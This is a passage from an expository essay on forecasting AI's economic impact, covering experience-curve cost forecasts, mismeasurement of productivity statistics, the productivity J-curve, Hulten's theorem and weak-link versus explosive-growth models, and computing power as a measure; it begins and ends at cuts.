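Here t is time in years, and A, B, r and w are constants that differ between technologies. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%.

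Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these and other rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year, forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule from Nordhaus that combines the two fitted the past data well but forecast badly.

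The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially too. Total output is then a function of time, so both laws predict the same path for costs. If production growth slows, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the old rate, while Wright's law predicts that they will fall more slowly. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two forecasts usually err in the same direction, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

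The errors grow quickly as forecasts extend further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The 2030 range was therefore compatible with almost no improvement after 2020.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so each year's cost starts from last year's and an unexpected rise or fall carries forward. The expected squared error in log cost is then approximately

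K² × (n − 1)/(n − 3) × (h + h²/n)

where K measures the year-to-year variation around the trend, n is the number of past yearly changes in the data, and h is the number of years ahead. The h term comes from future shocks and the h²/n term from error in the estimated trend.

Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, with K equal to 0.24. Extending that trend for ten years gives a 148-fold fall. The formula gives a typical error for this forecast of a factor of 2.5 in either direction with 30 years of data, and 6.4 with five years. Zhu's series of AI prices covers only eighteen months. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improved faster tended to have less predictable costs.

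Their results may make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster choosing a promising new technology can't know in advance whether it will improve.

Farmer and Lafond found that breaks in trend were not large or common enough in their data to make forecasting useless. But most of their series cover only a few decades, and the breaks that matter most for economic transformation may be rarer. In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus said the price of light improved only modestly from Babylonian times until about 1800, when the pace changed enormously. The price of computing broke from its trend in the 1940s. Someone who extended the earlier trend in 1945 would have expected calculations to become about 6% cheaper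 over the next decade, but they became about 90 times cheaper.

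## Whether official statistics miss technological progress

Nordhaus found that a conventional price index would have missed nearly all the progress in lighting. If official statistics contain similar errors across the whole economy, they can neither confirm nor refute a forecast about AI. Suppose a forecast says AI will raise annual productivity growth by one percentage point, but measured growth stays the same. The forecast may have been wrong, or AI may have produced the gain in a form that statisticians don't record.

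A constant error would do less harm. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, a rise in true growth from 2% to 3% still appears as a rise from 1.5% to 2.5%. The error can hide an acceleration only if it grows at the same time.

### The case for mismeasurement

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." One possible explanation was that the statistics were wrong. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, which reviewed the US consumer price index for the Senate, argued that the index overstated inflation. If so, official figures understated growth. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) reports that the commission put the missed improvements from new goods at half a percentage point a year or more. Video recorders and mobile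 phones, for example, entered the index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by about 80%.

*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2018) studies an error that arises when one company's product drives out another's. Statisticians no longer have a price for the old product, so they usually assume that its price changed in line with those of the products that survived. In a simple example, 80% of products don't improve, and their prices rise by 4%. The other 20% improve enough for their quality-adjusted prices to fall by 6%, and half of these improved products come from new producers. True inflation is 2%. A statistician who leaves out the new producers' products gets 2.9%, which makes measured growth 0.9 percentage points too low.

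To estimate the error for the US economy, Aghion and colleagues used market shares. If new shops and factories offer better value than statisticians assume, customers will move to them and existing ones will lose share:

missing growth = ln(s₀ ÷ s₁) ÷ (σ − 1)

Here s₀ and s₁ are last year's and this year's shares of employment at workplaces that operated in both years. The elasticity σ measures how readily customers switch between products. When they switch readily, a small advantage can explain a large loss of share, so the estimate of missing growth is lower. In retailing, where σ is about 3.2, a fall in the share from 98% to 96% would imply 0.9 percentage points of missing growth.

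| Period | Measured productivity growth (% a year) | Missing growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–95 | 1.80 | 0.52 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 |
| 2006–13 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Hotels, restaurants and shops accounted for more than 60% of the missing growth, and manufacturing for almost none. The estimates depend on strong assumptions. Aghion and colleagues counted new workplaces only after five years, and counting them immediately cuts average missing growth from 0.54 percentage points to 0.23. They also assumed that new products come from new workplaces. A software company that releases a much better program from the same office would not affect the estimate, so the method is poorly suited to AI.

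### Output and consumer benefit

GDP also leaves out the benefit people get from free digital services. If someone would pay $50 for a product and gets it for $20, GDP includes the $20 but not the other $30 of benefit, which economists call consumer surplus. If the product is free, GDP includes nothing, however much people value it.

In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. They estimated these benefits with experiments in which people chose between keeping a product and accepting money to give it up. Including Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and including improvements in smartphones added about 0.63.

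These gains are large, but they are not output missing from GDP. GDP values products at market prices and has never included consumer surplus, whether from social networks or drinking water. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf compare time on free websites to playing football with one's children. GDP includes the ball a family buys, but not the enjoyment the family produces with its own time.

The benefits of chatbots are mostly of this kind. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) asked American adults how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average among users rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the number of users grew from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplied together and annualized, these figures show consumer surplus rising from $116 billion to $172 billion a year, and the latter is roughly 0.6% of US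 GDP.

The median user asked for much less, $3.40 in 2025 and $11.40 in 2026. In results Collis presented for 2024, about 44% of users would have given up the tools for $1, and 12% would have refused $400. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority who say they value chatbots highly. Collis put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue from the tools.

Output and consumer benefit can move in opposite directions. A family that replaces a $200-a-month tutor with a free chatbot may be better off, but measured output of tutoring falls by $200 a month. Surveys of consumer surplus can help test a forecast about living standards but can't confirm a forecast that output will grow by 30% a year.

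### The slowdown after 2004

US labour productivity grew by 3.3% a year between 1995 and 2004, but by only 1.4% a year over the next decade. Smartphones, social networks and online video spread during the slower period, so some economists suspected that the slowdown was an illusion.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf recalculated growth in both periods. They used faster-falling prices for computers, communications equipment, specialised electronics and software, and counted more kinds of business spending as investment. Their corrections added 0.49 points a year to growth before 2004 and 0.18 points afterwards, which made the slowdown about 0.3 points larger.

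The official price index for computers became less accurate, understating the annual fall in prices by 8 percentage points in 1995–2004 and by 12 in 2004–14. The corrections still shrank because US production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. When a company invests in an imported computer, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import, so an error in its price cancels out of GDP. A ten-point error in the price of domestic production would have lowered measured growth by about 0.3 points when the share was 2.9%, and by 0.05 points when it was 0.5%.

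Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculated how much output would have to be missing from official statistics to account for the slowdown. Productivity growth in the whole economy was 0.324 percentage points lower per quarter after 2004 than in the previous decade. Over the 43 quarters to late 2015, the shortfall compounded to 15% of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year ($8,400 per person). If mismeasurement explained the whole slowdown, Americans were receiving that much in unrecorded benefits that had not existed in 2004.

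Syverson first compared countries. If official statistics were missing growth from digital products, the productivity slowdown should have been larger in countries that used or made more of them. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies, but the size of the slowdown was unrelated to the share of households with broadband. It was also unrelated to the size of the digital industries, once Syverson excluded Ireland as an outlier. But the broadband comparison covered only 25 countries, and its margin of error is wide enough that the slowdown could still have been about 0.7 percentage points a year larger in a country where 70% of households had broadband than in one where 30% did.

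Syverson then looked at how much people valued the internet. Estimates based on what households paid for broadband, scaled up to 2015, ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion, less than 5% of the missing output. A method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow gives a much higher figure because it counts the value of the time people spend online as well as the money they pay. Syverson valued every hour of free time at the average after-tax wage and added disposable income, which came to $128,400 a person. Goolsbee and Klenow's highest estimate puts the benefit of the internet at 3% of this total, or about $3,850. Multiplying that by the increase in the number of people with broadband since 2004 gives $842 billion. Even this generous figure, which is consumer surplus rather than output, is less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

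Another calculation assumed that all the missing output came from the industries that make computers, software, media and online services. Their real value added, which is their output minus the inputs they buy from other businesses, rose by 64% between 2004 and 2015, from about $850 billion to $1.4 trillion. To account for another $2.7 trillion, it would have had to rise by 380%. Prices in these industries would have had to fall by 9.3% a year instead of 1.4%. That is less than the figures for microprocessors, but it would be a large fall for a group that also includes films, broadcasting and telephone services. Output per worker would have had to rise by 363%. In durable-goods manufacturing, it rose by 83% during the boom of 1995–2004, the largest increase of any major sector.

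This calculation is less persuasive if the missing growth is in other industries, and Aghion and colleagues found most of it in restaurants and shops. But they estimated missing growth for the whole private economy outside farming, and it rose by only 0.17 percentage points after 2005, while measured growth fell by 1.70 points.

Syverson's last test compared two measures of the economy, one based on spending and one on income. If companies pay workers to make products that they then give away, the wages add to national income without adding much to spending. Measured income exceeded measured spending by an average of 0.4% of GDP between 2005 and 2014. However, the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom. Employees' share of income also fell from 54.9% in 2004 to 52.7% in 2014, while the share going to profits and other returns on capital rose.

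The studies suggest that the error in official growth is substantial but changes slowly. Between the boom and the slowdown, it grew by 0.17 points in one set of estimates and shrank by about 0.3 in another. Changes of that size could easily hide the gain of 0.1 points a year from AI forecast in the opening example, but only a small part of the 1.8-point gain, and they would not hide explosive growth.

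### The productivity J-curve

*Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson, 2018) lists four reasons why productivity growth might be disappointing even when technology seems impressive. Expectations for the technology may be too high, the statistics may be wrong, a few winners may capture the gains and waste resources defending them, or the benefits may take time to arrive. The productivity J-curve combines delay with mismeasurement.

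Suppose a company's 100 workers produce 100 units of output a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the company's work around AI and train their colleagues. This work is an investment, but statisticians don't count it as output. In the third year the ten return to their ordinary work, and the better organisation lets all 100 workers produce 104 units.

| Year | Workers reorganising | Measured output | Output including reorganisation |
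|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 104 | 104 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, stays low for a year, and then jumps by 16%. True productivity rises by only 4% and never falls. If a 20% annual return is normal for this kind of investment, the extra 4 units are just the return on the 20 units of work that the company invested. Accounts that included the investment would then show no gain in total factor productivity, but official accounts would show one because they leave it out.

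The effect on total factor productivity can reverse if the unmeasured investment keeps growing. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf show that, in the long run,

true growth in total factor productivity − measured growth = (investment's share of output − capital's share of income) × q

where q is the growth in investment, in percentage points a year, that statisticians miss. If the shares are 20% and 35% and q is 2, true labour productivity grows 0.4 points a year faster than measured, but true total factor productivity grows 0.3 points more slowly. The missing capital more than accounts for the missing output.

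There is some evidence that companies adopting AI go through a J-curve. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag cites research by McElheran and colleagues on US manufacturers in which AI first reduced labour productivity and later increased it. Brynjolfsson thinks the national data for 2025 show the upturn, although The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that spending on AI infrastructure could also explain the growth.

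The evidence that official statistics missed progress is weaker for the earlier slowdown. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf found that counting training, reorganisation and similar spending as investment raised annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points during the boom before 2004 but hardly changed it during the slowdown that followed, so including this spending makes the slowdown slightly larger.

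The J-curve can also make a forecast impossible to refute, because one would expect weak productivity early on whether or not the technology is useful. Forecasters can avoid this by stating in advance how much reorganisation they expect and when measured productivity should recover.

### AI in the national accounts

Businesses often rent AI by the token or by subscription. National accounts usually treat these payments as intermediate consumption, meaning inputs used up in making something else. GDP includes a baker's bread but doesn't count the flour separately, because the price of the bread already includes the cost of the flour.

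An inaccurate AI deflator has a limited effect on measured GDP when businesses use the AI as an input. Suppose a law firm rents an AI model, and statisticians overlook an improvement in its quality. They underestimate the AI company's real output and the law firm's inputs by the same amount. The AI company's productivity looks too low and the law firm's too high, but the errors cancel out in GDP unless the service is imported or exported. If the model helps the law firm produce more or better legal work, the gain appears in GDP only if statisticians measure legal services well.

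Errors in the price of AI sold to consumers do affect measured GDP, but the effect is still fairly small. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) put global revenue from AI software and services at about $72 billion in 2025, excluding AI features in older software. Even if all of it had been final sales in the US, it would have been only about 0.24% of a $30 trillion economy. If the deflator had missed a 40% fall in price, measured growth would then have been a little over 0.1 percentage points too low.

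Statisticians can also mistake investment for a running cost. If a company spends $1 million on AI services to build a system it will use for years, GDP should include the $1 million as investment. The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules covers some cases, such as software licences that last at least a year. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the revision leaves out pay-per-use access, which is how most companies buy AI.

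Software that companies write for their own use (own-account software) counts as investment, but it has no market price, so statisticians value it at its production cost. When Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf described the US method in 2016, the deflator blended the industry's input costs with the price of packaged software. Suppose ten programmers, each costing $150,000, write a company's software one year. The next year, five programmers using $100,000 of AI services write the same amount. Recorded spending falls from $1.5 million to $850,000. If the deflator stays the same because wages haven't changed, real investment in software appears to fall by 43%, even though the company produced as much software as before.

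A related error arises when a company adds an AI assistant to an office program and leaves the subscription price unchanged. A matched-model index treats the program as the same product and records no improvement. Some companies sell versions with and without AI features, and Bontadini and colleagues suggest using the price difference to track what customers pay for those features. But this method would still miss year-to-year improvements in the assistant.

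Researchers at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis want data on each industry's AI spending and deflators that hold the quality of AI constant. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) had to rely instead on a survey of which industries used AI most. In 2022 and 2023, prices in those industries grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than in others, after allowing for earlier differences. Highfill and Samuels don't claim that AI caused this, and high inflation in those years affected industries very unevenly.

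Bontadini and colleagues built a trial deflator from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. Token prices fell by 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% after the researchers divided each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. The adjustment depends on where Epoch AI set the zero on its scale. A model that scores 150 counts as 15% better than one that scores 130, but if every score were 100 points lower, the same model would count as 67% better. A hedonic regression avoids this problem because it uses the gaps between scores rather than their ratios.

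Brookings' *Counting AI*, by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, proposes an index of AI use by industry and region. AI companies already count the tokens they process, and they could report the totals without identifying customers. The index would be much more up to date than official surveys, but it would measure an input rather than finished work. For the longer term, Makridis and Brynjolfsson propose recording AI investment separately, adjusting software prices with benchmark scores, and creating supplementary accounts for the benefits to households.

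The US Census Bureau plans to ask businesses about their AI spending in the 2025 round of its annual economic survey. Goldschlag notes that by mid-2026 the bureau had published only the 2023 results, so the first AI spending figures may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

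## How savings on single tasks add up to economic growth

In the opening example, software made up 2% of all costs, and halving its cost saved 1% of output. That calculation uses a rule based on a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Most estimates of AI's effect on productivity start from it:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ cost share of the affected tasks × proportional cost saving

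Hulten's theorem holds for small changes in an economy where competition keeps prices in line with costs. Businesses in such an economy already use the cheapest mix of inputs. When one input gets slightly cheaper, they save money on what they already buy, and rearranging production adds almost nothing to that saving. After a large price cut, rearranging production can matter more than the original saving. The input's share of costs also changes as its price falls, so a forecaster can't keep multiplying by the old share.

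### A thousandfold fall in price

Suppose design makes up 4% of the cost of building a house, and AI makes design 1,000 times cheaper while other prices stay the same. If every house needs a fixed amount of design, the builder saves about 4%. If extra design can replace some of the labour and materials, the builder will use more design and save more.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily this happens. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of design raises the amount used, relative to other inputs, by about 2%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then

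output per unit of cost, relative to before = [(1 − s) + s × p^(1 − σ)]^(1/(σ − 1))

where s is the original cost share, p is the new price as a fraction of the old one, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes p^(−s).

| Elasticity | Gain if design is 10% cheaper | Gain if design is 1,000 times cheaper | Design's share of costs after the thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
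| 0 | 0.40% | 4% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 0.41% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.42% | 32% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.44% | about 41-fold | 98% |

If the price of design falls by 10%, Hulten's rule gives a gain of 0.4%, and the elasticity of substitution hardly matters. If the price falls a thousandfold, the size of the gain depends almost entirely on the elasticity. An elasticity below 1 limits the gain: at 0.5, even free design would raise output per unit of cost by only 8.5%. At an elasticity of 2, the builder would spend nearly the whole budget on design, which is implausible for a house but might make sense for a product that consists mostly of information.

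When a cheap input's share of costs shrinks, the shares of other inputs grow, and productivity growth depends more on inputs that improve slowly. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) estimates that this shift reduced total US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

The best-known application of Hulten's theorem to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024). Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and assumed that using it would be profitable for only about a quarter of those within ten years. According to MIT Sloan, that left about 5% of tasks and implied a rise in GDP of around 1% over the decade. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which compares several forecasts, lists Acemoglu's gain in total factor productivity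 as 0.53% or 0.66% over ten years. The higher figure implies an average saving of about 13% on the affected tasks.

The arithmetic is sound for savings of that size, but the inputs came from early studies of generative AI, so they reflect what the technology seemed able to do in 2023. In a 2024 reply, Aghion and Bunel made different empirical choices and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times the earlier estimate.

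*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updated one of the inputs using experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers. It projected that future models would make people 175% more productive on the affected tasks. Multiplying this by the 20% of tasks exposed to AI and by labour's 57% share of their costs gives a gain of 20% over ten years.

But a cost can't fall by 175%. Someone who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the time they did before, a saving of 64%, so Hulten's rule gives a gain of about 7%. Multiplying by the productivity increase instead gives the same answer as the formula above with an elasticity of 2, so the calculation implicitly assumes that businesses will shift heavily towards the tasks AI makes cheap. It also counts every exposed task, including those Acemoglu considered unprofitable to automate.

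Another reply is that estimates based on savings at the time of adoption leave out most of the gain from AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that a business automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a person, so the switch initially saves nothing. The gain comes over the following years, as the machine improves faster than the person would have.

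### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti also give the most developed argument that growth will accelerate slowly. They model production as a set of essential tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Tasks that remain slow or expensive are "weak links" that limit total output, however cheap the others become. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) similarly argued that growth is limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve.

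The elasticity of 0.3 comes from studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers, which give estimates from about 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits because the studies also capture businesses automating new tasks in response to prices, which makes substitution look easier than it is.

In their simplest calculation, AI does some tasks infinitely well while the output of every other task stays the same. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 0.9%. If AI took over half of all paid labour, which receives about a third of GDP, the gain would be 19%.

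That second figure leaves out anything the displaced workers might do next. At the other extreme, if they could expand all the remaining work in proportion and raise its output by half, the gain would be 78%. The result therefore depends on the elasticity, on whether accountants can become electricians or nurses, and on how long retraining takes.

For the historical part of the study, Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into two parts:

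growth in total factor productivity = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

Baseline growth includes growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources. In American private business since 1950, it has been at most about −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital received 35% of income. Together, these figures give the observed growth of 1.2% a year.

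If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of this growth would not have happened. Machines would still have improved at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement would have added little to growth.

The figures in this history are less reliable than their precision makes them look. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks businesses had automated by asking OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list essential tasks and judge how far each was automated in each decade. In its answers, the automated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If tasks were actually automated half as fast, the lower limit on the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The choice of 0.3 for the elasticity matters less here, since the lost growth is still at least 57% with an elasticity of 0.1.

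Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth. In their model, better machines help produce new ideas, which improve the machines further and let them do more tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040.

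Income in the fast scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. The model no longer describes a real economy at that point, but it does show that if AI can eventually do every task, weak links delay explosive growth but don't prevent it. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. The fast scenario also begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

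In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation is above 1. In the slow scenario it is 0.95, just below that threshold. Their approximate formula gives about 1.3 if the elasticity is 0.5 instead of 0.3, and published estimates of the elasticity range widely enough to include 0.5.

### Models of explosive growth

Economies can build more machines by saving and investing, but they can't produce more workers that way. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examine what happens if AI removes this limit. They assume that AI can do most or all of the tasks people do, so investment can expand the workforce as well as the stock of machines.

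One argument that AI could accelerate economic growth is based on returns to scale. With AI workers, extra output can pay for more equipment, workers and research. Studies of US productivity suggest that doubling research spending eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%, because new ideas get harder to find. Growth then keeps accelerating if doubling the number of machines and AI workers, with technology unchanged, raises output by at least 60%. Most economists would expect output to come closer to doubling, unless it is limited by land, energy or something else that is hard to expand.

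A second argument needs no improvement in technology at all. If AI workers are cheap enough, the economy can grow by 30% a year just by buying more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

To grow that fast, an economy that invests 20% of its output, which is typical of Western countries, would need AI workers that cost no more than about $15,000 each to build. That happens to match the paper's estimate, which combines 2023 hardware prices with a rough guess at how much computation the human brain performs. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to invest all of its output, and if it cost a tenth as much, only 4%.

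Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen this century. They take regulation and physical bottlenecks seriously, but criticize most objections for not being quantified.

The dispute with Jones and Tonetti is over whether and when AI will take over the last essential tasks, not over what full automation would do. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for decades, such as looking after a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor's blog reply, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), accepts their model but expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. On that assumption, it predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in a newer version of Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario. The reply relies partly on METR's time horizons,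 which are measured on tasks that involve no physical work.

Human labor could remain a bottleneck even in office work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it becomes the limit on growth. The argument is theoretical, and it would be much weaker if AI could reliably check its own work.

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up AI research have a more specific test. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would keep accelerating without growth in computing power or research staff only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9%, although it has been rising.

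Crossing that threshold would not be enough for explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving a training algorithm against a clear target, from the broader ones most paid work requires. AI could advance very quickly in narrow capabilities while still lacking the broader ones needed in the rest of the economy.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

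Nordhaus proposed looking for signs of explosive growth in national economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), "singularity" means a point after which rapid progress in computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. This can happen if computers and software substitute for labour with an elasticity above 1. Businesses would then spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, just as the builder did at an elasticity of 2.

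If that prediction is right, the tests should show computers and software making up a growing share of all capital, and capital receiving a growing share of income. Productivity and wages should rise faster and faster, and consumers should spend more of their budgets on the products whose prices are falling fastest.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, because the economy failed most of his tests for one. Productivity growth, for example, was not accelerating. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of computers and software in the capital stock, but so slowly that a singularity was about a century away if the trends continued.

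The data predate the spread of generative AI, so they can't rule out a later change. Jones and Tonetti report a similar indicator for computers alone. Computers' share of business income rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power became vastly cheaper. They take the fall as evidence that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. But in their model, the share falls when machines improve at tasks they already do and rises when machines take over new ones. A rising share for AI could therefore mean that AI is reaching more kinds of work, even if tasks remain poor substitutes for one another.

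Bontadini and colleagues propose tracking the income that goes to AI capital and its rental price. A few AI developers currently make most of the investment, so the early figures would mostly describe those companies. Spending by other industries would be a better sign of wider change.

### What the models need from a measure

All of these models require estimates of the share of work on which AI is cheaper than people, how much it saves on that work, and what work remains. Where data are missing, some forecasters use assumptions. *GATE* (2025), an interactive model hosted by Epoch AI, links computing power and algorithms to automation and then to output, and users can change the parameters.

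The effects of cheaper work and of wider AI use on output depend on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI makes 4% of work ten times cheaper. At an elasticity of 0.5, output per unit of cost rises by 5.7%. Making the same work another hundred times cheaper raises the gain to 8.2%, whereas a tenfold saving on 8% of work raises it to 11.9%. At an elasticity of 2, the extra price fall increases output far more than doubling the share of work does.

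If weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti believe, forecasters learn little when prices fall further for tasks that AI already does cheaply. A more useful measure would show when AI becomes cheaper than people at new kinds of work, including the cost of checking and correcting its results. It would also need to describe the remaining work in enough detail to show whether displaced workers could do it and whether AI is getting closer to doing it.

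## Computing power as a measure

Computing power is only an input, so it can't show where AI has become cheaper than people. Its advantage is that researchers can count it, often before anyone uses it. Forecasters tend to conflate four quantities: the computation used to train one model, the installed stock of AI chips, the capacity to run finished models, and spending. Epoch AI publishes estimates of all four, which are growing at different rates.

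| Quantity | Annual growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training one leading language model | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Installed stock of AI chips | 2.6-fold | Latest year |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Latest year |
| Spending on computing by Anthropic and by OpenAI | 4-fold and 3-fold | 2026 estimates |

### Training, chips, capacity and spending

Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Epoch AI estimates that this computation grows four- to sixfold a year (90% interval). The largest training run in its summary, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

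Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* measures the stock of AI chips by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The first release counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but sales suggest that growth will slow. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023.

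When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year accounts for 60% of all the capacity ever sold, so the stock soon grows at about the same rate as sales. Extrapolated over five years, growth of 3.3-fold a year would multiply the stock by 390, and growth of 2.5-fold by 98.

The capacity to run models depends on how quickly chips can fetch data from memory, as well as how quickly they do arithmetic. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a stored record of the text so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that fetching this data takes longer than the arithmetic. The delay is worst for agents, which build up long records as they carry out tasks in many steps, so faster memory helps them more than faster arithmetic does.

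*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. The size of the gap depends on how researchers model a chip. In May, Epoch AI had found that capacity for both short and long requests was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

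Capacity to run models also lacks a natural unit. By the May estimate, Nvidia's newest chips could together produce 20 billion tokens a second in response to 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million in response to 128,000-token requests.

Spending by one developer is a poor guide to the whole industry. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that investment by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown about 1.6-fold a year. The difference is partly because Anthropic and OpenAI have been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers still don't use most of those chips, so their share can keep growing for a while, but not indefinitely.

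### The case for compute

Measuring compute avoids the problem of models outgrowing their tests, because an operation in 2026 is still one step of arithmetic, as it was in 1986. A careful count still has to specify the precision of the numbers, because modern chips do much of their work on short 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which are quicker to process.

Forecasters can also anticipate changes in chip supply. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-speed memory up to 2027 to estimate potential chip production. The chips made in two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. The supply of chips is fairly predictable, but the number of agents they can run depends on the model, and the agents' economic effect depends on whether there is useful work for them.

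Capability has also risen with training compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so differences between them should come mostly from compute. The time horizon grew about 2.8-fold with each tenfold increase in training compute, and this relationship held reasonably well over four orders of magnitude.

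The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because their developers hadn't increased the training data in step with the models' size. Two model families are a small sample, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly.

### How compute forecasts set a threshold

To turn a compute trend into a date, a forecaster chooses an amount of training compute that should be enough for some ability, then calculates when developers will reach it:

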